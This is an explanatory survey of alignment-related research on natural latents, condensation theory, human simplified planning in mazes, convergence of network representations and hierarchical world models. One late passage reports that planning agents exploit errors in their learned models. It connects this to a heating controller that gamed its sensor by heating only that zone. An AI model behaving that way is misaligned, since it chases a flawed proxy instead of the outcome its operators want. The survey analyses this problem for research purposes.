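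Seven months later, in August 2026, Lorell published a new proof, developed with the help of language models and verified by the proof checker Lean. It establishes the conjecture for any two observables with finitely many values, but the first version only bounded the deterministic variable's error at 1,771 times that of the best stochastic variable. If the stochastic variable has a total error of 0.001 bits, the bound on the deterministic one is about 1.8 bits, which is no help if the variable has only two values. Other contributors soon reduced the multiple to 96, which lowers the bound in this example to 0.096 bits. Another result showed that the multiple must be at least 1.948, slightly above what Harwood and Gillen had found.

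The translation theorem does not depend on the faulty proof, because the 2025 paper uses the deterministic conditions throughout. The flaw left it unclear how many real cases the theorem covers. The new proof resolves this in principle, and a multiple close to 2 would make the result useful in practice.

### The criticisms of 2023

Two reviews of the programme appeared in 2023, before Wentworth and Lorell published the natural latent conditions. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner argued that the theorems then available didn't support the programme's central claim that very different minds will learn the same abstractions. They also wanted more precise definitions and more experiments. Nate Soares credited Wentworth with good intuitions, but found his technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming" on close inspection. Soares thought the other review was better than his own.

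The 2025 paper answers some of these objections. It states its definitions precisely, gives error bounds for finite systems, and proves a theorem about the latent variables of two agents. *Natural Latents: The Math* had already called the lack of a good treatment of approximation a major gap in the earlier work.

The paper proves that if Bob has a mediator, that mediator determines Alice's natural latent. It doesn't prove that Bob will have a mediator, or that he will represent Alice's variable in a usable form, so it doesn't establish the central claim. Wentworth and Lorell offer an intuitive argument for these further steps: a system that predicts one part of the world from another, and can pass only a few bits between them, has reason to use the smallest mediator. They report no experiments in the paper, but they cite evidence that trained neural networks arrive at similar internal representations,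 which could also be explained by similar training data.

A review published with *Natural Latents: The Math* raises a difficulty that the 2025 version does not resolve. An agent with ample computing power might replace the concept of a tree with a complete catalogue of kinds of tree. The catalogue determines whether something is a tree, so the theorem still holds, but finding trees in the agent's model may take a lot of work. If Bob stored an encrypted copy of X₁, his variable would determine Alice's equally well, but without the key he might never be able to work hers out.

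### Goals over natural latents

A natural latent is a good candidate for the variable in a goal because the goal can then survive a change of model that meets the assumptions. If Alice's utility depends only on her natural latent, Bob can give each value of his variable the utility of the matching value of hers. This is de Blanc's method, except that he had to search for a map and accept the best one he found, whereas here a theorem limits how bad the match can be.

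In the coin example, suppose Alice values a majority of heads in the first batch at 10 and a majority of tails at 0, and Bob's variable is the bias. His uncertainty about her variable is at most 0.058 bits. If he always assumes the more probable majority, he will be wrong at most 2.9% of the time and misjudge her utility by at most 0.29 on average.

That average is over what the two agents expect to observe, but an agent pursuing the goal may change what happens. Under the central boiler, the room's temperature was an exact natural latent over its four zones, but it stopped being one once the controller could heat a single zone. The natural latent conditions don't cover interventions, so an agent would also have to test the variable against its own possible actions, as in causal abstraction.

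The conditions also don't depend on the agent's memory limits or its loss. They identify the smallest variable that accounts for everything two parts of the world share, but a bounded agent may not need all of that information. The conditions have no counterpart to β, which sets the information bottleneck's trade-off between memory and prediction. Under them, the heating controller would keep any humidity reading that two rooms share, even when using a bit of memory for temperature instead would reduce its loss more.

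Natural latents also don't depend on what the agent values, and people often value things that leave few traces. The owner of the engraved plaque in space will never see any trace of it. The manager sees only an unreliable signature, so whether the recipient has his parcel isn't redundant over her observations, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the robot's model will contain that variable.

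## Condensation: dividing a description into concepts, 2025 to 2026

A natural latent is a single variable that accounts for everything a group of observables share, and many groups have no such variable. Suppose three offices share one heating switch, and the first two also share a corridor light. The heating alone doesn't explain everything the first two offices have in common, and you can't tell from the third office whether the corridor light is on. The three offices therefore have no natural latent, even though the arrangement is simple to describe.

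Sam Eisenstat's paper *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) handles such cases by allowing a separate latent variable for each group of observables. Eisenstat defines a score for comparing ways of dividing a description, and proves that two agents whose divisions score well enough have closely related concepts.

### Compression and condensation

Suppose an agent records the weather from Monday to Friday, and each day is equally likely to be sunny, cloudy or rainy. There are 3⁵ = 243 possible records. The agent can number them from 0 to 242, with Friday's weather changing fastest, and store the number in eight bits. That is 1.6 bits per day, close to the minimum of 1.58. But to find out whether it rained on Friday, the agent has to read all eight bits. If it keeps a separate entry for each day, with 0 for sun, 10 for cloud and 11 for rain, it needs 1.67 bits per day on average and can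 look up Friday alone.

*Condensation and relevance* (Demski, 2026) uses a similar example to show how compression mixes information about different days. Condensation also saves space but keeps the information in parts that the agent can read separately.

Demski compares the theory to running an information desk in *Condensation* (2025), his earlier review of Eisenstat's paper. Visitors ask one or more questions from a fixed list, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of those questions. The aim is to minimize the amount of text fetched, regardless of how much storage or thinking by the clerk this takes. Since fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, the material on those equations should have its own notebook, tagged with both subjects. The clerk then fetches it only once for a visitor who asks about both.

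### How the score works

Eisenstat calls the observables X₁, …, Xₙ "given variables", because they can be anything the agent wants to know about, including things it has inferred. A latent variable model has one latent Y_A for each non-empty group A of observables, though most of these latents can be constants. Y_A contributes to every observable in A. Together, the latents that contribute to an observable must determine it exactly.

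To answer a question about a group Q of observables, the agent reads every latent that contributes to at least one of them. The conditioned score of the question is

σ(Q) = Σ H(Y_A | the latents of all larger groups that contain A),

where the sum covers every group A that overlaps Q. Whenever the agent reads Y_A, it also reads the latents of the larger groups, so it can use them to shorten Y_A. A simpler version of the score adds up the entropies without this saving.

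The latents the agent reads determine the answer, so σ(Q) is never less than H(X_Q), the joint entropy of the observables in Q. Harwood (2026) explains in *Condensation* that this entropy is also a lower bound on the average length of any code for those observables. A model is a perfect condensation if σ(Q) equals H(X_Q) for every possible question Q.

For example, suppose a caretaker reports on two offices. Each report gives the state of the building's heating, which is the same for both offices, and whether that office's window is open. The three facts are independent fair bits. The table shows each question's score in bits.

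| How the agent stores the facts | Office 1 | Office 2 | Both offices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating in a shared latent, each window in its own | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Everything in one shared latent | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A full report for each office | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Lowest possible score | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Only the first arrangement is perfect. Putting everything in one latent takes three bits, but the agent has to read the state of both windows to answer a question about one. Storing two full reports works well for questions about one office, but the agent reads the state of the heating twice when a question covers both. The case for a shared latent therefore depends on the agent being asked about both offices at once.

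The agent must also assign each latent to the right group. *Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives an example in which a fair coin picks the topic of three words, animals or tools, and each word is then one of two from that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". If the agent assigns the topic to the last two words only, it must store a second copy with the first word. The score for a question about the first two words then rises from 3 bits to 4.

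The amount by which a score exceeds its minimum has two parts:

σ(Q) − H(X_Q) = H(latents read | X_Q) + D.

The first part is the uncertainty about the latents that would remain if the agent knew the answer. D is a Kullback-Leibler divergence that measures how much the latents depend on each other beyond what the larger groups explain.

Suppose the building has two wings of five windows each, its lights are on mainly during working hours, and the agent stores "working hours" as a shared latent and each wing's pattern of lights separately. A question about one wing then scores 0.04 bits above the minimum, because that wing's lights leave 0.04 bits of uncertainty about whether it is working hours. A question about both wings scores almost exactly the minimum, compared with 0.92 bits above it without the shared latent. With one window in each wing, the shared latent is much less useful. It adds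 0.47 bits to the score for a question about one window, and it reduces the excess for a question about both only from 0.32 bits to 0.26.

### Several levels at once

Suppose an agent wants to describe 36 points on a plane. The points form two pairs of clusters, and the clusters in each pair lie close together. All four clusters have the same shape, which may be round or stretched along either diagonal. The agent knows which points belong together, but not where the clusters are or what shape they have.

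One way to model the points is to predict each from all the earlier ones. This model scores perfectly on a question about all 36 points. But the last point depends on every earlier variable, so the agent has to read all 36 variables to answer a question about that point alone. A neural network that turns one random vector into the whole picture has the same drawback for every point.

A better model has one latent for the common shape, two for the centres of the pairs, four for the centres of the clusters, and 36 for the remaining details of individual points. That makes 43 latents, whereas having one for every possible group of points would take about 69 billion. The agent reads four latents to answer a question about one point.

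The scores are still higher than ideal, because one point gives only a rough idea of where its cluster's centre is. The excess shrinks when a question includes more points from the same cluster. A low score across many questions requires latents for both clusters and pairs of clusters, so no one had to choose between the two levels.

### When two agents must agree

Eisenstat's Theorem 5.10 gives two conditions that a latent variable model must meet to be a perfect condensation, and that together are enough:

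- **Reconstruction:** every observable in A determines Y_A by itself.
- **Independence:** once an agent knows the latents of all larger groups that contain A, Y_A is independent of every other latent except those of smaller groups inside A.

The two offices meet both conditions, because either report reveals the state of the heating, and the windows are independent of the heating and of each other.

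If two perfect condensations have the same observables, then for any group A, Y_A and the latents of all larger groups containing A together determine the corresponding latents in the other condensation, and vice versa (Theorem 5.15).

The theorem applies to bundles because individual latents can differ. Suppose Alice stores whether the window in office 1 is open, while Bob stores whether the window is open exactly when the heating is on. Bob's bit is also independent of the heating, and the two together determine whether the window is open, so his scores are the same as Alice's: 2, 2 and 3. But his bit alone gives no information about hers. A goal of keeping the window closed therefore refers to one latent in Alice's model and two in Bob's.

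For two observables, the agreement follows from Wentworth and Lorell's theorem that a mediator determines whatever is redundant. In a perfect condensation, the shared latent is a mediator, because the observables are independent given it, and it is redundant, because each observable determines it. The shared latents of any two perfect condensations therefore determine each other. With more observables, the same argument works for any pair if the bundle of all latents that contribute to both takes the place of the shared latent.

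For imperfect condensations, Theorem 6.8 bounds the uncertainty that remains about a latent in one model once an agent knows a chosen set of latents from the other. The bound adds two kinds of error: how poorly certain groups of observables reveal the latent, and how much dependence remains between parts of the other model that should be independent. Some information about a concept may end up in neighbouring concepts, so choosing a larger set than the exact theorem requires often helps, but the match is then less precise because one concept corresponds to several.

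Some observables have no perfect condensation. Suppose two switches control a staircase lamp, which is on when exactly one switch is up, and each switch is up half the time. Any two of the three observables are independent, so a perfect condensation couldn't have any shared latents. But without shared latents, a question about all three scores 3 bits, although 2 would be enough because any two determine the third. Demski notes that in cases like this even a nearly perfect condensation may not exist, so the lower bound is less informative than Shannon's bound for compression, which practical codes can almost reach.

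### Natural latents as a special case

Any exact natural latent gives a perfect condensation. The agent puts the natural latent in the latent shared by all the observables, stores each observable in its own latent, and leaves the other latents constant. If the natural latent meets the mediation and redundancy conditions with errors of at most ε, every score is within 2ε of its minimum. The agreement theorem for natural latents is therefore a special case of the one for condensation.

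Conversely, suppose every score is within ε of its minimum. For any group of observables, the agent can bundle all the latents that contribute to more than one of them. This bundle mediates between the observables with an error of at most ε, but recovering it may require all but one of them. In the example of the three offices, the bundle consists of the heating and the corridor light. Any two offices reveal both, but the third office alone reveals only the heating.

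A group of observables has a natural latent in the usual sense, one that each observable reveals by itself, when no smaller group inside it shares anything further. For example, the heating and the corridor light together form an exact natural latent over the first two offices. One condensation can therefore provide natural latents for many groups.

With condensation, agents also don't have to choose how to group the observables beforehand, as they do with natural latents. In the building with a temperature sensor and a light sensor in each of two rooms, the natural latent depends on whether the agents group the readings by room or by type of sensor. If all four readings are separate observables, the perfect condensation has one latent for the heating switch, shared by the two temperature sensors, and another for the lighting switch, shared by the two light sensors. However, the agents must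 still start with the same four readings.

### What a small memory gains

Demski argues that condensation suits an agent that has plenty of storage but can only think about a few things at a time. It produces "local relevance", meaning that the agent can answer typical questions by reading a small part of what it has stored. For example, a reader can tell whether a number is negative by looking for a minus sign, and can work out a person's age from the date of birth on an identity card. Judging the quality of a painting, by contrast, requires looking at the whole canvas. Demski compares the record of which latents contribute to which observables to a library's card catalogue.

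The score doesn't count the catalogue or anything else that never varies. In the clustering example, it counts reading the position of a cluster's centre, but it treats the fact that there are four clusters as background knowledge, even though a bounded agent has to store that too.

Demski also describes an algorithmic version of the theory, which uses actual text instead of random variables. This version counts the instructions for interpreting the other notebooks, because they take up space in a notebook that the clerk always fetches. But it handles small amounts of information badly. If a coin lands heads 99,999 times in 100,000, a flip carries only about 0.00018 bits of information, but recording the result still takes one full binary digit. So if each flip is a separate observable, the agent gains nothing by storing the coin's bias. Demski suggests either grouping the flips or using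 symbols whose length depends on their probability, but isn't sure how best to develop the second idea.

### What the agent needs first

Eisenstat defines a good condensation but gives no algorithm for finding one, as Kirchner points out. Three words can form seven groups, and each extra word roughly doubles the number, so fifty words can form more than 10¹⁵. Calculating a score also requires the joint probabilities of the observables. Even for the 36 points, whose distribution was designed by hand, some of the entropies were estimated by sampling.

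The choice of observables can determine whether a method finds shared structure. Kirchner used word positions as observables and found shared structure in the openings of children's stories, where phrases such as "once upon a time" occupy the same positions. The same method found almost nothing in random stretches of web text. The web text may still contain many shared concepts, but they don't appear at fixed positions.

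The score also doesn't count computation. An agent could scramble a latent with any reversible code without changing its entropy, so even a perfect condensation may be very hard to use. Demski lists this as a limitation. In the discussion below his review, he says the theory still provides some evidence that different minds will organise the same problem in similar ways, since it proves that they do under some conditions. A commenter doubts how strong this evidence is, arguing that mathematical theories of this kind tend to leave out important matters, such as how much computation is needed, and to rely on questionable assumptions that make their theorems easy to misread. The staircase lamp example supports the worry about assumptions, because the conditions for agreement can fail even in a system that simple.

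Another commenter suspects that the best arrangement is one notebook per question, which would mean the theory doesn't explain shared concepts. Under the tagging rule, that arrangement is usually not the best. With a notebook for each office, the clerk fetches 4 bits to answer a question about both offices, when 3 would be enough.

The objection is stronger if the clerk doesn't have to follow the tagging rule. The agent could then store a compressed answer for every combination of questions and fetch only the one it needs. It would always read the minimum, but it would store 7 bits for the two offices instead of 3, and with ten observables it would need 1,023 answers. Demski finds the rule artificial and suggests replacing it with a trade-off between storage and retrieval. An agent that cared only about storage would keep one compressed message, while one that cared only about retrieval would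 keep an answer for every combination, so shared concepts would be useful somewhere in between.

### Concepts that take many observations to recover

A perfect condensation requires every relevant observable to reveal a latent by itself, which is rarely possible with noisy evidence. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) proposes a weaker standard, almost perfect condensation. It requires that there aren't too many latents, that any sufficiently large subset of the observables in A nearly determines the latent Y_A, and that the independence conditions nearly hold.

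In Eisenstat's example, someone draws several dice with unknown biases from a bag, and each observation is the sum of the rolls of two of them. A single sum gives little information about either die's bias. But if each die contributes to enough observations, and no two dice contribute to nearly the same ones, the biases are the latents of an almost perfect condensation.

How closely two such models must agree depends on whether their latents are well separated, meaning that different shared latents contribute to sufficiently different sets of observables. If both models are well separated, their widely shared latents should match one to one. If only one is, each of its latents should correspond to a set of latents in the other. If neither is, a few latents in one model still determine each latent in the other. Eisenstat says theorems like these can be proved but doesn't give the proofs there,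 and calls the dice example somewhat artificial.

Counting observables isn't always a good way to measure evidence. Ten neighbouring points in a picture reveal less about the outline of a tree than ten scattered ones. Eisenstat therefore considers letting the modeller specify which sets of points are informative enough, but would prefer a theory that determined this too. The definition also has trouble separating the concept of a tree from that of a branch when the branch makes up half the tree. An observer should be able to recognise a tree without looking at one small twig, but she may need to see a branch that large.

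In a random walk, there may be no single best division. Suppose a walker moves one step left or right at random each second. Alice divides the record at second 512 and stores the walker's position then, while Bob divides it at second 500. The two halves are independent given the position at the cut, so both divisions are legitimate, and both agents then divide the halves in the same way. If Alice knows only the position Bob stored at second 500, her estimate of the position at second 512 is typically off by 3.5 steps. If she also knows a position he stored at second 516, the error falls to 1.7 steps. A few of Bob's latents thus nearly determine each of Alice's, but there is no one-to-one match. Eisenstat asks whether anything stronger holds in such cases, and whether the same analysis applies to the different coarse-grained variables that physicists use for magnets near a critical temperature.

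Demski reports that Eisenstat thinks Wentworth's approach is too objective, and that he wants a theory of what agents can have in common that doesn't assume one correct way to represent the world. The theorems about perfect condensation don't fit that aim well, because they imply that the concepts are essentially unique once the observables are fixed. The random walk example fits it better, because Alice and Bob can translate between their models without sharing a single cut.

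### Which questions matter

In the information-desk version, each set of questions has a probability, and the clerk tries to keep the average amount of text low. A perfect condensation is best for any probabilities because it reaches the minimum for every question. The probabilities matter when no perfect condensation exists. For the staircase lamp, storing the three observables separately adds 1 bit to questions about all three, while storing both switches in one shared latent adds 1 bit to questions about a single observable. Separate storage is better if the agent asks about one observable more often than about all three.

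These weights measure how often a question comes up, which may have little to do with how much the answer matters. An agent rarely needs to ask whether a building is on fire, but a slow answer could be disastrous. Neither Demski's two essays nor the first part of Eisenstat's research directions works out how to weight questions by what the agent values. Demski suggests that a better account of practical relevance might lead to better versions of the theory.

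Even with such weights, the agent couldn't use condensation to decide what to forget, because the latents must determine every observable exactly. Its values can affect what it stores only through the list of observables. A heating controller whose list includes the outdoor temperature to a tenth of a degree has to store the temperature that precisely. It can drop other details about the weather if the list includes only whether the pipes will freeze tonight, but someone has to decide that this is the right observable before the theory applies.

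## Tests on people and trained networks, 2022 to 2026

People leave most of the world out of their plans, and experimenters can compare what they leave out with what an ideal planner would leave out. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) did this with mazes in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, which Nature published in 2022.

Each maze was an 11-by-11 grid with a fixed cross of black walls in the middle and seven blue obstacles that changed from maze to maze. Participants moved a dot from a starting square to a goal. In most of the experiments they could see the whole maze while they planned, so they could have taken every obstacle into account.

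Ho and colleagues call a simplified version of a task a construal. In the mazes, a construal is a subset of the obstacles. The planner works out the best route as if only those obstacles existed, then follows it in the real maze. The value of a construal c is

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|,

where π_c is the plan made with c, U(π_c) is that plan's utility in the real maze, and |c| is the number of obstacles in c. Each step loses 1, and so does each obstacle the planner represents.

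Suppose an obstacle blocks the direct route, and the shortest way around it takes 12 steps. A planner that leaves out the obstacle will walk into it and stay there, for a total loss of 100 at the model's discount factor of 0.99. If the planner includes the obstacle, the loss from walking falls to 11.4, and the penalty of 1 for including it brings the total to 12.4. Including a second obstacle that doesn't affect the route raises the total to 13.4, so the planner should leave that one out.

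Seven obstacles give 128 possible construals, since each obstacle can be included or left out. The model plans with every construal, scores each plan in the real maze, and picks a construal at random with probabilities that strongly favour the best. The probability that the chosen construal includes a given obstacle is the model's prediction of how much attention people will pay to that obstacle. Ho and colleagues call this value-guided construal.

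### What people noticed and remembered

Ho and colleagues asked 161 participants, after each of twelve mazes, to rate how aware they had been of each obstacle, and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The average rating was 0.133 higher when the model's prediction for an obstacle was one standard deviation higher. The increase was 0.115 for another 162 participants, who had to plan in advance because the obstacles vanished after their first move.

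A third experiment, with 156 people, used four mazes in which some obstacles mattered even though they were far from the best route, for instance because they blocked a tempting alternative. Half of them took a memory test in which they saw two obstacles and had to pick the one that had been in the maze. An increase of one standard deviation in the model's prediction nearly doubled the odds of a correct answer. In two further experiments, 346 people could see an obstacle only while they held the mouse over it, and the same increase roughly doubled the odds that they would look at it.

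Ho and colleagues ran two control groups to test whether people remembered obstacles because they had stared at them or moved past them, rather than because they had used them to plan. One group saw the same patterns for the same length of time while watching for a red dot. The other followed a trail of crumbs along an earlier participant's route. After allowing for these groups' answers, the effect on the odds of a correct answer fell only slightly, from a factor of 1.9 to 1.8. The effect on people's confidence in their answers fell by more than half, so confidence is weaker evidence about planning.

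Ho and colleagues also tested ten rival predictors, including two kinds of step-by-step search, distance from bottlenecks in the maze, and distance from the route. They combined these with value-guided construal in one statistical model, then removed each predictor in turn. The table shows how much each removal worsened the fit, measured by the Akaike information criterion, which rewards accuracy and penalises extra predictors.

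| Measure | Without value-guided construal | Without distance from the route |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness, first mazes | 499 | 1,080 |
| Awareness after planning in advance, full trials | 280 | 508 |
| Awareness after planning in advance, trials stopped early | 204 | 244 |
| Awareness, mazes with distant but relevant obstacles | 484 | 72 |
| Correct recall, same mazes | 112 | 6 |
| Looking with the mouse, first mazes | 292 | 163 |
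| Looking with the mouse, mazes with distant but relevant obstacles | 181 | 15 |

In the first three rows, distance from the route explains more than value-guided construal does. Ordinary mazes can't separate the two explanations well, because relevant obstacles usually lie near the route. Value-guided construal clearly does better in the mazes with distant but relevant obstacles, which can separate them. This is good evidence that people's attention to an obstacle depends on how it affects their plan.

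### Finding a simplification without trying them all

A bounded agent couldn't use the model as a procedure, because planning 128 times takes far more work than planning once with every obstacle included. Ho and colleagues don't claim that people use it this way. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure that people could follow.

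Their planner starts with only the goal, the dot and the central cross. It simulates moving one step, looks at the part of the maze near the simulated position, and adds any obstacle it is about to hit before simulating the next step. Obstacles it hasn't needed for a while gradually fade from memory. The construal is whatever is in memory at the end, so the planner never has to compare construals.

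The two models differ when two routes look equally good at the start and an obstacle blocks one of them further on. Value-guided construal always includes that obstacle, because ignoring it could lead to the wrong choice. The just-in-time planner includes it only if it happens to simulate that route first.

Chen and colleagues reanalysed all nine experiments reported by Ho and colleagues. On the memory test the models were nearly tied, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.93 with people's answers. On the mouse experiments the just-in-time model's correlations were much higher than those of value-guided construal, at 0.88 against 0.65 in the first set of mazes and 0.95 against 0.74 in the second. The mouse comparison is somewhat unfair to value-guided construal, which scores construals as if the planner already knew where every obstacle was, because these participants had to find the obstacles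 first.

Chen and colleagues also tested the methods in 40 randomly generated mazes, penalizing each method for computation and for the number of obstacles it stored. The just-in-time planner scored best under most combinations of the two penalties. Value-guided construal scored best only when there was no penalty for computation and a low one for storage, and planning with every obstacle scored best when the penalty was high for computation and low for storage.

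The procedure relies on the maze staying in view and obstacles mattering only at close range. The same is true of the second task Chen and colleagues used, in which people predict where a ball will land after falling through a set of bumpers. A delivery robot planning its route from the ground floor can't see the corridor upstairs, so it would need another way to decide which doors to consider.

### Details that are easier to keep together

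The cost term |c| gives every obstacle the same weight. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026) found that for people this weight depends on the layout. They reanalysed two of the earlier datasets and ran a new eye-tracking experiment. People who noticed an obstacle's two nearest neighbours tended to notice that obstacle as well, whether or not it mattered for the route. People who noticed the obstacles farthest from it were less likely to notice it.

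They then changed the model by averaging its predictions over obstacles within three squares of one another, like a spotlight that can't light up one object alone. The new model fitted the awareness ratings better in all three datasets. But in the new experiment, the improvement came only from mazes with relevant obstacles on both sides. When the relevant obstacles were mostly on one side, people's ratings were close to the original model's predictions, and the original model fitted better.

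Oddly, participants finished faster when their awareness departed further from the original model. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues suggest that maze layout may explain this, since mazes with the relevant obstacles on one side were easier to navigate. Participants also solved 95% of the mazes in under 20 seconds with almost no detours, so the task was too easy to show much about how a bad simplification hurts performance.

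These results matter for inferring a person's goals from her actions. If she walks straight across a patch of ice, an observer who assumes that she took the ice into account will conclude that she doesn't mind it, but she may have left it out of her plan. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) extends value-guided construal to the problem of inferring from behaviour which details a person tends to ignore.

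The maze experiments support the idea that people choose details by weighing their usefulness against the mental effort of representing them, but only for the choice of which obstacles to include. Every construal keeps the full maze's squares, moves and goal, so participants didn't have to invent a coarser term, such as "the left-hand passage". The experiments therefore can't show what people do when a new model can't represent their goal.

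### Do separately trained networks agree?

The theory of natural latents suggests that some abstractions belong to any good model of the world. If so, networks trained separately should develop similar internal representations. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that they increasingly do, and that they are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

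A network represents each input as a list of numbers, so one can measure how close two inputs are. Huh and colleagues compared a vision network with a language network using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. They found each picture's nearest neighbours among the pictures, and its caption's nearest neighbours among the captions. The score is the average share of a picture's neighbours whose captions are also neighbours of its caption, so 1 is perfect agreement.

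Huh and colleagues found that language networks that were better at predicting text also agreed more with vision networks. Among 78 vision networks, those that could solve more tasks were more alike. But the highest score between vision and language was only 0.16. The test used 1,024 pictures and compared each one's ten nearest neighbours in the two networks, so a score of 0.16 means that 1.6 of the ten matched on average, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with large differences still to explain.

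There are three proposed reasons why different networks might converge on similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to be able to represent the best solution, and training favours simple solutions. If the second reason is right, two small networks may settle on different representations because neither has room for the best one. Agreement could therefore be weakest among the bounded agents that most need to simplify.

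Huh and colleagues also prove convergence for an idealised world in which every event has exactly one picture and one description. Certain networks learn to measure the similarity of two inputs a and b as log [P(a,b)/(P(a)P(b))], which reflects how much more often they occur close together than by chance. If two events each make up 10% of the record, and 4% of nearby pairs contain the first followed by the second, the similarity is log₂(0.04/0.01) = 2 bits. The number is the same whether the network is trained on pictures or text, because each picture corresponds to exactly one description.

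Real captions leave things out, and some sentences have no obvious picture. Huh and colleagues give the example "I believe in the freedom of speech". They found that more detailed captions made the vision and language networks agree more, as their argument predicts.

### Agreement about neighbours

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure it. Measures that compare the whole arrangement of inputs give higher scores to networks that use more numbers per input, even when the networks are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 30 layers each have 900 pairs of layers, and the best of 900 scores can be high by chance. Larger networks usually have both more layers and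 more numbers per layer, so they would seem to converge even if they weren't converging.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the pictures, then repeated the comparison many times, including the search for the best layers. A score counts only to the extent that it exceeds nearly all the shuffled scores. For example, if the real score is 0.6 and 95% of the shuffled scores are below 0.5, the corrected score is (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2.

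The researchers then tested how closely each measure tracked the language network's ability across 204 pairs of vision and language networks. For linear CKA, a common measure of how similarly two networks arrange all their inputs, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. For the nearest-neighbour measure, it stayed near 0.85. More able language networks agreed more with the vision networks on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are.

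Two networks can agree on each point's nearest neighbour but disagree about distances. For example, four points on a line might lie at 0, 1, 3 and 7 in one network and at 0, 1, 10 and 100 in another. Each point has the same nearest neighbour in both, but the last gap is four times the first in one network and ninety times the first in the other. A goal such as "find something like this" could transfer between these networks, but "stay within this distance" could not.

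*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the surviving and failing measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. So the contrast between local agreement and global disagreement may have more than one explanation. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that any score depends on the test inputs as well as the networks.

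Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that more capable language models still agree more with vision networks, provided the test captions are clean and informative. Some researchers had thought newer language models no longer followed this trend. Vision and language networks trained separately can even agree more than the two halves of a system trained to match pictures with text, but they agree far less than two vision networks or two language networks do.

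### Convergence on the world, or on human records of it

Nearly all of these networks learn from photographs and text that people made. People choose what to photograph, caption what they find important, and mostly record objects of roughly their own size. Two networks could agree about trees because trees are a natural way to divide up the world, or because both learned from human records that already divide it that way. Shuffling the captions doesn't distinguish these explanations, since it destroys the agreement in either case.

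Collecting more varied data helps only partly, because even satellite images and medical scans come from instruments that people designed to detect what interested them. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to build systems that reason like people, which could cause convergence even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. They also expect systems built for a single narrow purpose to find shortcuts that other systems don't share.

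Philosophical critics reject the inference that networks with similar representations have captured the structure of reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different networks share some structure but calls the Platonic interpretation unmotivated. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the agreement between networks may reflect spurious correlations, and that a stronger version of the hypothesis would need to examine how networks use their representations in tasks.

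The objection about human data is strong against the claim that very different minds would share our abstractions, because these experiments hardly test that claim. It matters less for the delivery robot. If the robot and the person who gives it orders both learned "office" from human life, they may well mean the same thing by it.

The translation theorem for natural latents concerns whether one agent can compute its own variable from another's, and even close agreement about neighbours wouldn't show that it can. Comparisons of pictures and captions also don't involve actions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) examines whether networks that learn to predict the effects of actions also develop similar internal dynamics.

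### Agents that plan at several levels

A learned world model is a network that predicts what will happen after an action, usually in terms of its own compressed description of each camera image. Its errors grow with every step it predicts. *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning* (Schiewer, Subramoney and Wiskott, 2024) builds on a type of model whose predictions are useful for only about 15 to 20 steps. A second model that predicts six steps at a time could look about 100 steps ahead with the same number of predictions.

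Schiewer and colleagues trained a stack of such models, each with a longer fixed stride than the one below. At the upper level, an agent chooses an abstract action, and the model predicts where it will lead. That prediction becomes a goal for an agent at the lower level, which has a fixed number of steps to reach it. The system made decisions at two levels, but its final rewards were no better than those of traditional methods. Schiewer and colleagues traced much of the difficulty to the upper level, where the agent exploited errors in the model.

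The controller that heated only the sensor's zone exploited its model in the same way. The problem gets worse as an agent considers more plans. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good, and the model's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-looking plan will seem about 3.2 better than it is. With ten plans, it will seem about 1.5 better.

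The plan that looks best at an abstract level may include a subgoal that the lower level can't reach, such as a position on the far side of a wall. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls such a subgoal "a model-induced fiction" rather than an abstraction. The soundness condition from logic-based planning rules out these subgoals, but there is no proof that learned models meet it.

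Two systems from 2026 nevertheless gain a great deal from a second or third level:

- *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) trains a slow and a fast model that share one compressed description of the scene. The slow model's first prediction becomes the target for the fast one. Given a single picture of the finished task, a real robot arm picked up an object and put it in place in 70% of attempts, while a planner with one level never succeeded.
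- *H-JEPA* (2026) trains all its levels together and gives each its own description. In a simulated maze that a four-legged "ant" has to cross, three levels raised the success rate from 18% to 73% and used less computation for planning.

An extra level of planning doesn't always help. *Mind the Gap* (2026) added a slower model on top of an existing one-level planner, which was left unchanged. This did not improve control over long distances. One cause was that the upper planner chose actions unlike any in the model's training data, where its predictions were unreliable. Whether the second level helped depended on keeping the search within the range of that data and on how the agent carried out its plans.

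In *H-JEPA*, the upper levels kept the ant's position and the layout of the maze but lost the pose of its legs, though nobody specified what to leave out. Simon and Ando's account of time scales plausibly explains this. The legs move quickly, so their present pose is much less useful than the ant's present position for predicting where it will be much later. According to the experiments, part of the gain comes from stating the goal in these coarser terms. But, as with Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris's four-legged robot, those terms can't express a goal about the position of a leg.

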